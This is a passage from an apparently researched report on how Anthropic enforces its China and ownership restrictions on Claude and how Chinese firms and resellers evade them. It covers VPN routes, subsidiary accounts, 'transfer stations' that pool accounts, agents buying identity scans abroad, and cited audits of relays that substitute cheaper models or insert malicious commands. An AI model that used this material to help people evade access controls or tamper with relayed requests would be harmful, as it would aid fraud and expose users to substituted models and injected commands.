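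Customers enforce parts of the policy themselves. In April 2026 Goldman Sachs removed Claude from the internal AI platform its bankers used in Hong Kong. According to Reuters' *Goldman Sachs bars Hong Kong bankers from Anthropic AI use, FT reports* (2026), the bank had consulted Anthropic and settled on a strict reading of its contract. Goldman is American, so the ownership rule did not affect it, but Hong Kong is an unsupported region. A bank with a compliance department and a valuable contract will check its own staff at no expense to Anthropic, but a company that hides its Chinese parent has no reason to do so.

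### Closures, appeals and wrongful bans

Anthropic publishes half-yearly totals of accounts closed for all kinds of breach, but does not report closures under the regional policy separately. The figures below come from Anthropic (2025) for the first half of 2025, *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* for the second half, and Yuan for 2026.

| Period | Accounts closed | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
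|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

Anthropic closed nearly eight times as many accounts in the first half of 2026 as in the previous six months, and a larger share of appeals succeeded. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it closed accounts faster. It is also possible that more honest users appealed, or that Anthropic reviewed appeals more generously.

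The success rate of appeals is a poor measure of wrongful closures because many honest users never appeal and some dishonest ones win. In 2024, users of a Chinese forum circulated an appeal template in which the writer claimed to be an American on a business trip to China who had been forced to use a proxy. At least one user reported getting an account back with it. Yuan wrote that another user recovered an account by writing only "I use it for coding."

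Yuan's other examples suggest that the closures were erratic. One adult lost a year-old account because Anthropic's system classified him as under 18. Anthropic closed another user's new account a minute after he paid for it, then restored his old one on appeal and apologized. He subscribed again using the same card and connection. A third user, who took no precautions, still had three working accounts even though his computer was set to Shanghai time and Claude's memory recorded that he was in mainland China.

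A mistaken ban does more harm to a business than to an individual user. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* described companies losing access across a whole organisation and warned that access, appeals and billing might not stay synchronised. An eligible firm that had built its product on the API could lose its service while it waited to prove that Tencent, with a 30% stake, did not control it.

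Enforcement also costs Anthropic money, though it is impossible to say how much of that cost relates to ownership. Customers it identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms provided 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026). That is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33.2 billion revenue. Yuan assumed that Chinese users accounted for a considerable part of this amount, but Anthropic did not break it down. Anthropic warned investors that stricter enforcement might slow its growth.

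### Privacy against the company's reasons

Anthropic's case for identity checks is strongest when people open accounts in bulk. The distillation campaigns it described together used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts, and having to find a real face and document for each one would make such a campaign slower and more expensive. The same check does almost nothing to stop a Chinese-owned company with a real office in Singapore and a real employee.

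Users who comply take on a risk they cannot undo, because Persona can collect a passport image and a scan of their facial geometry, and they cannot change their face after a data breach. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reported in April that some users feared Anthropic would store the data and use it for other purposes. Anthropic promised not to train its models on the data and said it did not copy the images to its own systems.

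Anthropic's assurances became less specific. On the earlier help page, Anthropic said Persona had to delete the data within limits Anthropic had set. The later page omitted this and referred to "fraud prevention partners" in the plural, though it still pointed readers to the privacy policy. The Miami Herald reported that an Anthropic spokesperson did not say when Persona deletes the documents. Roblox, another Persona customer, says it deletes users' images immediately after processing them.

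The earlier page had also listed possible reasons for a ban after an identity check, including "account creation from an unsupported location". The later page mentioned only repeated breaches of Anthropic's policies or terms, along with unspecified other reasons. A Russian subscriber in New Zealand would not have learned from it that his location might be the problem, or that proof of residence, such as a tenancy agreement, might help his appeal more than another copy of his passport.

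## How Chinese users and firms still reach Claude

Anthropic's checks make Claude harder to use in China but have not stopped its use there. In April 2026, seven months after the ownership rule took effect, Osawa wrote in *Anthropic’s ID Verification Imperils Chinese Founders* that Claude had "quietly flourished in China" because big technology firms and start-ups were getting around the restrictions.

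Much of the demand comes from programmers. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, published in June 2026, quoted Zilan Qian, a researcher at the Oxford China Policy Lab. She estimated that Chinese models were six to nine months behind American ones and said the gap was obvious in coding. Chinese users can generally keep a ChatGPT account by using a VPN, a foreign phone number and a foreign payment method. Claude users who take the same precautions often report losing their accounts without warning, so many people prefer to pay someone else to maintain their access.

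### Access through an employer

The best evidence about companies is the Financial Times report of July 2026, which described three arrangements that differ mainly in who holds the account.

Ant Financial, the Alibaba affiliate behind the payment app Alipay, gave its employees corporate Claude accounts to use through its Singapore-linked intranet. According to *Anthropic拟全面封禁地下通道* (2026), an account of the report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, such a set-up is attractive because the Singapore subsidiary buys Claude in a supported country and engineers in China only have to log in to the company network.

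If Ant's users were in China, as the report implies, they were breaking the old location rule as well as the ownership rule.

In 2026, ByteDance began letting engineers expense personal Claude subscriptions, according to five employees cited in OODA Loop's summary, and the engineers used VPNs to log in. According to the same summary, ByteDance does not facilitate access to Claude. Anthropic might disagree, because its statement to the Financial Times, quoted by The News International, prohibits "accessing or facilitating access to Claude" from unsupported regions, and paying for someone's subscription looks a lot like facilitating access. But the subscription is a contract with the engineer, so in practice Anthropic can only close the engineer's account.

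Other companies, unnamed in the summaries, bought Claude on Microsoft's Azure cloud through foreign subsidiaries. 新智元 describes requests passing from the parent company through its Singapore subsidiary to Claude on Azure, with answers returning the same way. Microsoft began offering Claude only after the ownership rule took effect, so these cannot have been old accounts that Anthropic had yet to close.

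The practices broke Anthropic's terms of service but neither US nor Chinese law, according to *Anthropic targets loopholes used by Chinese firms to access Claude, FT reports* (2026). 新智元 wrote that US controls aim mainly at computing power, so using a model through an API is at most a breach of contract. That may not hold for every model, since The Next Web wrote in the same month that US rules blocked direct access to a handful of frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos.

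None of these accounts gives the number of employees involved or the amount the companies spent, and only anecdotes indicate how typical the three arrangements are. *Claude Code's Future in China?* (2026), an issue of political scientist Jeff Ding's newsletter ChinAI, translated a popular post from the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. The post's writer, who uses the name Morgan, described something close to ByteDance's scheme as normal at big technology firms. According to Morgan, employees use personal subscriptions, go through intermediaries or get friends to pay, and the employer, which is not officially involved, ignores this or reimburses them.

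Ding thought the post drew on inside knowledge but was overblown in predicting that every large Chinese technology company would ban Claude Code within days. One of his readers said Alibaba employees had described using Claude through an internal platform that ran their tasks in the cloud. This account is unconfirmed and comes from a conversation around mid-2025, before the ownership rule.

### How a transfer station works

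Large companies rarely use transfer stations, according to 新智元, because they do not want an unknown intermediary to see their code or business plans. The stations mostly serve people without a Singapore subsidiary. The fullest account of the trade is Qian (2026), published in the newsletter ChinaTalk in May and based partly on informal conversations with people who know the trade.

Suppose a programmer in Chengdu wants to use Claude Code. Anthropic blocks payments from Chinese banks, so she pays a station in yuan through WeChat or Alipay. Her software sends its requests to the station's server, which is outside China. The station forwards each request through one of the many Claude accounts it controls and passes the answer back. She needs neither a VPN nor a foreign card. Anthropic sees a request from the station's server, on an account in someone else's name.

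The station usually gets those accounts from merchants who register or buy them in bulk. Other suppliers provide foreign phone numbers and payment cards, and some specialists study Anthropic's software to see when its detection methods change. The station's operator takes payments, spreads requests across the accounts and replaces accounts that Anthropic closes or seems about to close. Some customers buy access wholesale and resell it to individuals on Taobao, the Chinese shopping site.

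Few participants handle more than one or two of these steps, which makes the trade hard to shut down. If Anthropic closes every account at one station, the merchants still have accounts to sell and the customers still want Claude. Qian wrote that the suppliers can set up a replacement within hours.

Anthropic's identity checks have created more work for the suppliers. Qian described agents who travel to lower-income countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people willing to pass a check in person. She compared this to an earlier black market in iris scans for Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project, where scans collected in Cambodia and Kenya sold for under $30. A person who sells a face scan to a Claude reseller may later find that someone has used it to open a fraudulent bank account, so enforcing the rule can harm people with no connection to Anthropic or China.

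Nobody has published the size of the market. One indication is a single proxy network, managing more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts, that Anthropic reported in February 2026. Anthropic and the White House, which issued a memo on the subject on 23 April, both described such networks as tools that Chinese AI labs use for distillation. Qian argued that this misreads them, because the same trade sells to professors, students, hobbyists and ordinary programmers. Both descriptions can be true, since a lab can buy from the same merchants as a student. But if Qian is right, a network of 20,000 accounts is weak evidence by itself that a lab is behind it.

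A transfer station works much like a legitimate model router such as OpenRouter, which passes requests to many developers' models under open agreements with them, but stations do this without permission. Qian wrote that stations are technically not allowed in China either, where an AI service needs a government filing and a security assessment. Small stations mostly escape punishment, but the risk grows with the business. 新智元 included stations among the routes that break no country's law, which seems wrong on Qian's account and is certainly wrong for any station that pays with stolen cards.

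### Where the discount comes from

Stations usually charge 1 yuan for tokens that Anthropic sells for $1, a discount of about 86% at seven yuan to the dollar. Qian put the normal discount at 70% to 90%, though some stations charge even less. Chinese developers explain the prices with the phrase "one fish, three meals" (一鱼三吃), meaning an operator earns money from the same customer in three ways.

The simplest method is to buy access cheaply and resell it at a markup. Anthropic gives new API accounts $5 of free credit, which a merchant can collect thousands of times. Some people sell their unused allowances, and others resell access bought at corporate or educational discounts. Operators also split one $200-a-month Max plan among several customers, because heavy use costs much less under a flat subscription than through the API.

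At 1 yuan per dollar of tokens, an operator recovers the $200 once customers have used

$200 × 7 = $1,400

worth of tokens at Anthropic's API prices, and everything after that is profit. At 5% of the official price, the lowest that Qian mentioned, the plan would have to yield $4,000 worth. Accounts bought with stolen cards cost the operator almost nothing, but she could not establish how large a share of the supply they make up.

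An operator can also give customers a cheaper model than the one they paid for. Someone who selects Claude Opus may get answers from a smaller Claude model or a Chinese one such as GLM or Qwen, relabelled as Opus. This can save the operator a lot, since Sonnet 4 cost a fifth as much as Opus 4 in May 2025. Customers may notice only on difficult tasks, when the model seems to have become stupid (降智).

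Inflated usage has a similar effect. Anthropic charges much less to reread text it has recently processed for the same account, which matters in programming because each request repeats most of the previous ones. A station that keeps switching accounts loses this discount, and its customers pay full price for the repeated text. Some operators may do this on purpose, but customers cannot tell whether it is deliberate or a side effect of switching.

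The logs are the third source of income. Every prompt, answer and piece of code passes through the operator's server in readable form. Records of programmers solving real problems with Claude, including which solutions they accepted, would be useful for training another model. Several Chinese developers said that the markup only brings in customers and the profit comes from the logs. Qian could not verify that operators systematically collect and sell logs, or identify who would buy them. Datasets of Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning with no clear source circulate on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, but anyone with an ordinary account could have produced them.

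Older prices suggest that buyers get the discount by giving up control of the account. ChinaTalk's *How to Use Banned US Models in China*, an earlier article by Qian, found a seller offering an official Claude Pro account for 199 yuan ($27) a month, when Anthropic charged $20. A login to Claude through the seller's own mirror site cost only 65 yuan ($9).

The intermediary can also cause harm unrelated to the model. Claude Code and similar tools run commands on a programmer's computer, and an intermediary can insert its own commands into the answers it passes on. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development? (2026)* cites a study of 428 routers in which nine (about 2%) inserted malicious commands and 18 (about 4%) misused passwords or access keys that passed through them. A customer has little chance of knowing which routers these are.

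### What audits of resold models found

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an audit led from the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, is the source of two figures quoted in Chinese press coverage of resold models. It reported performance up to 47.21% below the official API and failure in 45.83% of identity tests. The figures are accurate, but they measure different things, and neither is about Claude.

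The team started by searching the published code of research papers from two 2024 conferences for unofficial API addresses. It then looked for the same addresses elsewhere on GitHub and repeated the search until it found no new ones. The team found 17 services, used in 187 papers. The operators of 15 gave no verifiable identity, and four services had closed by the time the team wrote up its results.

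Between September and December 2025 the team tested three of the 17 services, chosen for their popularity and range of models. (Qian writes that the researchers audited all 17.) All three sold the same eight models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, giving 24 combinations of service and model. The team sent identical questions to each service and to the official APIs, repeated this three times, and compared the answers.

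The worst single result, a drop of up to 47.21 percentage points, came on a set of medical exam questions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.82% of them correctly through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. Across all the medical and legal questions, the three services lost 15 to 17 points on average. On mathematics and science, the best of them lost only 2.64 points.

For the identity tests, the team used a program that recognises a model from its answers to a fixed set of questions. Eleven of the 24 combinations (about 46%) failed. Two services that advertised GPT-5 returned answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small Chinese open-weight model. But four of the eleven matched a model at least as strong as the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. A reseller gains little by giving customers a better model, so some of these matches may be mistakes. In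 the team's controlled trial, the program wrongly failed 3% of honest services.

The two headline figures also reflect different faults. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the 47-point drop, passed the identity test at all three services. The team guessed that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced to save money. If so, a reseller can make a model perform worse without swapping it for another, and an identity test would miss it.

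Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, bought access to Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra or both from 20 relays, half of them cheaper than the official API. For each model, they chose 25 questions that the real model usually answered correctly and cheaper models often missed, and asked each question five times. Seven of the ten cheaper relays gave significantly different results from the official API for at least one model, compared with two of the other ten.

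For Opus 5 alone, eight of the 20 relays differed from Anthropic's own API. The worst got 41% of answers right, while the API got 100%. A substitute model could cause such a gap, but so could altered instructions or settings.

When the team retested 35 combinations of relay and model 11 to 18 days later, seven gave a different result, so a relay that passes one month can fail the next. Five relays also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for identical requests. At Opus 4's 2025 price of $15 per million input tokens, 60,000 extra tokens would add 90 cents to a request. The team found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers, but four relays returned commands for the user's computer even though the request had told them not to.

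It is unclear whether paying more gets users an honest service. Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and quality across their 24 combinations. Wu and colleagues found more problems among cheap relays, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.07).

Neither team tested Claude the way Chinese buyers usually get it. Zhang and colleagues chose services that evade regional restrictions but left out Claude, while Wu and colleagues tested Claude only at relays with an English interface that took cards or PayPal. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) audited 28 resold models on six platforms and found that seven, mostly expensive proprietary models, did not behave like the originals. All three audits found that a large minority of what they tested was suspect, so Claude from transfer stations is probably not much better.

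*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that buyers could use to check whether a relay station is substituting another model. It repeatedly asks the model to make trivial choices, such as picking a number or a colour. Models favour different answers, and 250 requests, costing less than five cents in total, were usually enough to expose a substitute. The test needs a record of how the real model answers, which a buyer in China cannot easily make without access to the official API, though someone abroad could publish one. A dishonest operator could also learn to recognise the test questions and send only those to the real Claude.

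### Why an ownership test misses these routes

To apply the ownership rule, Anthropic has to know which company is using Claude. How much it can learn from the account depends on the route.

| Route | Account holder | Actual user | What a check of the account holder's owners would find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate account, as at Ant | Singapore subsidiary | The group's staff, apparently in China | The Chinese parent |
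| Reimbursed subscription, as at ByteDance | An engineer | The same engineer | Nothing, because a person has no shareholders |
| Azure through a subsidiary | Microsoft's customer abroad | Staff of the subsidiary or its parent | The Chinese parent, if Microsoft looks |
| Transfer station | Whoever registered the account | The station's customers | Nothing about the customers |

The rule works best for corporate accounts. Ant's Singapore entity has registered owners, and Anthropic could have identified it from public records. Ant's staff still had corporate accounts in 2026, which suggests a failure to check or to act more than a flaw in the rule.

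The same is partly true of Azure, where the looking falls mainly to Microsoft.

When ByteDance reimburses an engineer for a Claude subscription, Anthropic can't apply its ownership rule, because the engineer signs up as a private person and the employer appears only on an expense claim that Anthropic never sees. Anthropic has to rely on evidence of location instead, such as VPN use or the computer's time zone. The location rule would bar the engineer even if ByteDance were American.

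When people use Claude through a transfer station, Anthropic cannot see their location or employer. The account may belong to a real person in a supported country who has passed every check, while a student, a Chinese carmaker and an AI lab may all be using it on the same afternoon. Even perfect ownership records for every account holder would reveal nothing about these users.

Anthropic can still look for a station by its behaviour, since one person does not usually write code in forty projects at once. It also uses a system called Clio to look for patterns across accounts and conversations. But Qian pointed out that closing the accounts does not stop the underlying use, and that someone who splits a harmful project into innocent-looking requests across several accounts is much harder to spot than an automated spammer. The problem extends beyond China, because a terrorist who wanted to use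 Claude without leaving a trace could buy from the same resellers.

### Whether access fell after September 2025

No published figure shows whether Chinese use of Claude fell after the rule took effect. Reporting since then shows only that it continued. Ant's accounts could be what is left of a much larger number, or one example among hundreds still in use.

Anthropic has the best evidence. It could compare how much customers it has traced to Chinese owners spent in August 2025 with how much such customers spent a year later, including through cloud providers. It has not published either figure.

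The executive's estimate of lost revenue implies that Anthropic expected a real drop in use among companies it could identify. The later Azure purchases show that at least some Chinese-controlled companies found another way to get Claude. Alibaba's alleged 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 suggest that covert use could still be very large well after the rule. But these exchanges are probably weak evidence about ordinary companies, which were not trying to copy the model.

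The evidence on which coding tools Chinese programmers use comes from single points in time, so repeated surveys would help. The writer Afra Wang met a few dozen AI developers in Shanghai, Hangzhou and nearby Liangzhu in January 2026 and found none who used Chinese coding tools. They used Claude Code and other foreign products, though Wang acknowledged possible confirmation bias in her sample. By contrast, the market research firm IDC gave Alibaba's coding tool Qoder 47.6% of the Chinese market. Ding suspected that IDC had asked companies which tools they had adopted, which would miss employees who quietly used Claude instead. Neither source has a comparable figure from before September 2025.

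Some of the Claude use recorded in Singapore might come from China. Singapore had the highest use of Claude per person in the world in April 2026, Qian noted, and requests relayed from China through a server there would count towards its total. She credited her own VPN connection through Singapore with letting her use Claude in mainland China without an identity check. But Singapore is a rich city with many technology companies and would probably rank high anyway. A sudden drop or jump in its use after September 2025 would be more informative than the ranking.

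The price of resold access may be the best indirect evidence of the rule's effect. If Anthropic had made Claude much scarcer in China, resellers should have been able to charge more. Qian's earlier article reported that stations sold API access at 70% to 90% below the official price. Those listings probably predate the rule, because they included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic replaced in May 2025. In May 2026 she reported the same range of discounts.

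This suggests that the rule had not squeezed the resale market by then. The comparison is rough, because a station can hold its price steady by substituting cheap models more often or selling more of its customers' data, and Anthropic had introduced identity checks only a month earlier. Prices from the second half of 2026 would be a better test, since they would reflect those checks and the stricter enforcement that followed in July.

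## How Chinese companies and the Chinese government responded

Ant Financial and ByteDance quietly kept using Claude after the rule. Other Chinese companies responded publicly, starting with Anthropic's competitors, who saw a chance to win its customers.

### Offers to Claude's customers

Zhipu, the Beijing developer also known as Z.ai, offered Claude users a migration plan on WeChat on Friday 5 September 2025, within hours of the announcement. According to Telecom Live's *China’s AI startup Zhipu offers plan for Claude AI users to migrate* (2025), Claude API customers could switch to Zhipu's GLM-4.5 model by replacing the API's web address. That works only if Zhipu's service accepts requests in Claude's format, so Zhipu had probably built the compatibility before it knew about the rule.

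According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI*, Zhipu's offer included 20 million free tokens, three times the throughput of Claude's base tier, and a developer package at "a fraction" of Claude's price. At Sonnet 4's prices, 20 million tokens would have cost $60 as input or $300 as output. A customer spending $100,000 a year on Claude would use that many in about a day, so the free tokens covered little more than a trial.

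Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business, made a similar offer. It gave developers free tokens and instructions for connecting Claude Code to its own service, which let them keep Anthropic's program but use a different model. The connection used the same setting that Anthropic's hidden marker later depended on. Developers could also choose an alternative based on Trae, ByteDance's coding tool.

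Both companies were repeating what Alibaba did in 2024. When OpenAI restricted API access from China that year, Alibaba's cloud business offered free tokens and low prices to developers who switched to its Qwen-plus model. The 2025 offers also reached far more people than the customers Anthropic had just barred. Zhipu posted on a Chinese social network, where most readers live in China and were already excluded by the location rule. The new rule did not formally change their access, but it was a good occasion to advertise. There is no public count of the customers who switched.

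### Trae and other products that lost Claude

ByteDance's coding tool, Trae, has a Chinese version and an international one. *Anthropic bans Chinese-controlled entities from accessing Claude models* (Chang and Hsiao) described Trae as based in Singapore, which makes it a clear example of the businesses the rule was meant for. On 4 November 2025, users of the international version shared an email saying they would lose access to Claude. Trae attributed this to "service adjustments", according to GMT8 Press' *Byte and Tencent's AI programming tools have both removed the Claude model* (2025). Tencent's coding tool dropped Claude too.

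The part of the email that GMT8 Press quoted did not mention Anthropic's rule, but KrASIA's *ByteDance app drops Anthropic’s Claude models* (2025) linked the removal to the rule. Trae went on offering Claude for two months after the announcement, which is odd because the rule was supposed to take effect immediately and ByteDance's ownership of Trae was well known. Anthropic may have given ByteDance notice, or the two companies may have argued about the rule. Chang and Hsiao wrote that Trae removed Claude immediately once Anthropic enforced the policy, which suggests that enforcement came well after the announcement.

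ByteDance told Trae users that they could still choose GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1. The first two are from OpenAI and Google, so ByteDance partly replaced one American model with others. In 2026, a ChinaTalk reader reported that the Trae they had downloaded "just had western models", and that ByteDance's own new Doubao model seemed to be available only in the Chinese version.

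Some of the people who lost access to Claude in ByteDance's Trae were still eligible to use Claude. A programmer in Brazil with no connection to China, for example, could subscribe directly with Anthropic, so Anthropic may have recovered some of the lost sales.

Manus is the best-known Chinese-founded company abroad whose ownership nearly changed. It develops AI agents, and its praise for Sonnet 4 appeared in Anthropic's Claude 4 announcement. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026), a digest of Chinese technology news, noted that China blocked Meta's acquisition of Manus on 27 April 2026 and ordered the parties to undo the deal. With Meta as its American owner, Manus would have easily passed Anthropic's ownership test. But ETO did not link the deal to Claude, and Manus had other obvious reasons to sell to Meta.

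A Chinese-founded business could become eligible for Claude by selling itself to an American or European buyer, but the Manus case shows that Beijing may block the sale. There is no documented case of a company moving or changing owners because of Anthropic's rule.

### Alibaba's ban on Claude Code

Ten months after Anthropic barred Alibaba's subsidiaries from Claude, Alibaba told its staff to stop using Claude Code from 10 July 2026. Shen (2026), in *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns*, quoted an internal notice of 2 July in which Alibaba wrote that Claude Code had been found to carry "back-door risks" and that the company had put the tool on a list of high-risk software. Alibaba owns Shen's newspaper, the South China Morning Post.

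Reports differ on the scope of Alibaba's ban. The notice Shen quoted mentions only Claude Code, but an insider cited in Caixin's *Alibaba Bans Staff From Using Anthropic AI Tools Over Security Concerns* (2026) said employees would have to uninstall Anthropic's models and agent products and switch to Qoder, Alibaba's own coding tool. AsiaOne's *Alibaba to ban employees from using Anthropic's coding tool, source says* (2026) reports that neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions.

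The back door was the marker in Claude Code that flagged some requests connected with China. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba bans Anthropic's Claude Code* noted that Alibaba's name was reportedly on the marker's list of Chinese companies, which gave it a direct reason to object. But Anthropic had merged the change removing the marker on 1 July, the day before the notice. If the marker had been Alibaba's only worry, it could have told staff to install the next version.

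In *Alibaba Is Said to Ban Staff From Using Claude Code* (Chen, 2026), Guo Tao, an AI expert outside the company, gave a broader explanation. Alibaba had previously encouraged staff to use both Chinese and foreign AI tools, and its programmers often used Claude Code. After Anthropic accused it of distillation in June and began suspending Chinese users, Guo said, Alibaba concluded that its research data could leak or be traced. Less flatteringly for Alibaba, any further request from its offices could also have given Anthropic more evidence for what it had just told the US Senate, that operators affiliated with Alibaba were copying Claude.

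Alibaba also gained users for Qoder, though it would probably have wanted them even without Anthropic's rule. ByteDance announced a ban on the foreign coding tools Cursor and Windsurf in May 2025, four months before the rule, while promoting Trae to its staff, according to BestHub's *Why Another Tech Giant Is Banning the Cursor AI Coding Tool*. BestHub, a weak source, also wrote that Amazon told its engineers to prefer its own tool, Kiro. Technology companies often encourage their staff to use the products they sell.

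The ban may not have changed much in practice. The ChinAI reader who had heard about Alibaba's internal Claude platform asked the same employees again after the news broke. They said they had preferred running Claude Code on their own work computers because it was much more convenient and the model was better than what they got in Qoder. This account is second-hand and concerns a few people, but it suggests that Qoder was not yet a good substitute.

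### Official comment

The foreign ministry said almost nothing about the rule itself. When the news agency AFP asked about Anthropic's decision at the ministry's regular briefing on 5 September 2025, spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that he was "not familiar with the specifics", then added that China opposes politicising trade and technology and using them as weapons. The transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 5, 2025*, shows that he opened his answer on possible Mexican tariffs with the same phrase. Two days later, the state broadcaster CGTN repeated his comment in *U.S. AI startup Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities* (2025) without adding to it.

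Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, published a fuller response on 13 September. In *Anthropic's Ban Fails to Curb China's Booming AI Industry*, Liang and Hu (2025) accused Anthropic of making false claims about foreign companies serving armies and intelligence services. They argued that Chinese companies with any foresight would not rely on American AI, and that Anthropic was losing experience as well as money by leaving the market.

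Officials became much more specific in July 2026, after the marker was discovered. On 8 July the National Vulnerability Database, a cybersecurity platform run by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, called Claude Code "a serious threat" to Chinese users. *Anthropic hits back after China warns of Claude Code ‘backdoor’ risks* (Chow, 2026) reported that the warning covered versions 2.1.91 to 2.1.196, released between April and late June. *China warns of "security backdoor" in Anthropic AI coding tool* (CBS News, 2026) reported the platform's claim that the tool could send users' locations and identity-related identifiers to Anthropic without their consent.

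The claim had some basis but went beyond what independent programmers had found. The marker was active only when a user had redirected Claude Code's requests, and it could help Anthropic recognise a company or a reseller. It was far less intrusive than a tool that collects documents or pinpoints somebody's address.

Officials used a Chinese ministry's platform to tell users to uninstall the affected versions of Claude Code or upgrade to a newer one. Anthropic replied that people in China should not have been using it. Ding, who writes ChinAI, took the advice to upgrade as a sign that officials knew developers might be unwilling to give the tool up. That may be right, but security notices for any software usually recommend the repaired version, so the advice is weak evidence.

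Later that month China's commerce ministry responded to American threats of sanctions over distillation, a separate matter from the ownership rule. In *MOFCOM Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, the ministry's spokesperson objected to the United States "politicizing and instrumentalising" technology and trade, much as Guo Jiakun had ten months earlier. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while also arguing that distillation is common in both countries. This was the government's first direct reply to the accusation that Moonshot had used distillation to build its Kimi K3 model.

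Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, attacked Anthropic by name in a 2026 post titled "Anthropic Has Contracted the American Disease". According to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*, the post's argument was mainly about planned talks between the US and Chinese governments. The account claimed that the United States wanted China to accept safety limits partly defined by American companies.

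None of these statements announced a penalty for Anthropic, and it is hard to see what penalty would have been useful. Anthropic had no authorised customers in China to lose. A formal ban on Claude would have hurt Chinese programmers more than the company, and it would have helped enforce Anthropic's own restrictions.

### Yao Shunyu and the developers

Yao Shunyu, a physicist who had joined Anthropic in October 2024, resigned on 19 September 2025, about two weeks after the announcement. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributed about 40% of his decision to the company's "anti-china statements". He objected in particular to a recent public announcement that, he wrote, called China an "adversarial nation". He did not name the announcement, but he most likely meant the September post. The passages quoted in the press use "adversarial" to describe military and intelligence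 services, not a nation, so he may have been paraphrasing.

He gave several reasons for leaving, though some coverage of his departure could suggest that the rule alone drove him out. He called the other 60% of his reasons "more complicated" and said he could not explain most of it because it involved internal information. He also wanted experience at more than one AI company. He believed that most of his colleagues would disagree with the statement about China, and he still recommended Anthropic to physicists starting out in AI.

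Yao then joined Google DeepMind, another American-owned lab, so his skills did not go to a Chinese competitor. His departure is evidence that Anthropic's language alienated staff, an effect the revenue estimate did not include. How many others felt the same way is unknown.

Among developers in China, the marker seems to have caused more anger than the ownership rule. Ding translated the top answers to a question on the Chinese site Zhihu about Alibaba's ban. The thread had 1.6 million views and 315 replies. One popular answer ranked Anthropic as the American company second most unfriendly to China, after TikTok, presumably a joke about TikTok's new ownership. Another user recalled that an Alibaba-linked software library had once covered users' buttons in snow on Christmas Day without warning. Users called that a back door too, and some large companies made their programmers switch to other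 libraries. The user thought it would be bizarre to forgive Anthropic for something worse.

The angry answers are easy to find because readers vote for them. In 2026, academics and engineers at several Chinese technology companies told WIRED that they preferred Claude to Chinese models for writing code and were eager to try each new version. Many people evidently resented Anthropic and still wanted its product.

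### Whether the rule speeds up Chinese substitutes

One objection to the ownership rule is that companies cut off from Claude will turn to Chinese models, which will improve faster as a result. Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, predicted that most foreigners who could not use the best American models would settle for "good enough" Chinese ones at a fraction of the cost. He was writing about the June 2026 US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and about JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs cutting off their Hong Kong bankers. Liang and Hu had made a similar argument about Anthropic's rule, comparing it with American restrictions on chips. They relied largely on Reddit comments as evidence that the rule would help Chinese developers.

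The argument holds for the ownership rule only if the barred companies moved to Chinese models, and the evidence that they did is mixed. Trae moved partly to OpenAI and Google, and Ant's staff still had Claude accounts in 2026. Zhipu and Volcano Engine presumably won some customers, but not necessarily ones the rule had newly barred.

The argument also holds only if those customers matter to Chinese developers. Anthropic estimated the lost revenue at the low hundreds of millions of dollars. If the barred companies had been spending $300 million a year and had moved all of it to Chinese developers charging a fifth as much, those developers would have received $60 million a year. Chen reported that Alibaba alone was earning 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) a year from cloud computing and AI, so the extra sales would equal about 0.4% of that.

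User feedback is probably a better measure than money, though. Morgan, the Zhihu writer who predicted that all the big companies would ban Claude Code, noted that their programmers rarely used the coding tools their employers made. Morgan expected the tools to improve once the programmers had to use them, because any tool gets better with enough users and steady feedback. This is a better version of the objection than Lo's, since a few thousand demanding engineers could be worth more to a developer than their fees, but it depends on the engineers actually giving up Claude.

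Chinese models were popular by mid-2026. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the four most-used models on OpenRouter, a large American model router, came from DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent and Xiaomi. OpenRouter is open to developers worldwide, most of whom the ownership rule does not affect, and its figures exclude companies that buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. Fortune attributed the models' popularity in developing countries to their trade-off between price and performance.

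The ownership rule does not apply to American companies, but some of them use Chinese AI too. Airbnb and Uber have both acknowledged using it internally, according to KrASIA's *Chinese AI usage by US firms soared after Mythos restrictions*, which named rising costs as a problem for users of the leading models. The article's title also indicates that use by American firms rose after the June 2026 order. If companies that were free to buy Claude were also moving to Chinese models, much of the shift would have happened without the rule.

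Several other causes were at work before or alongside it:

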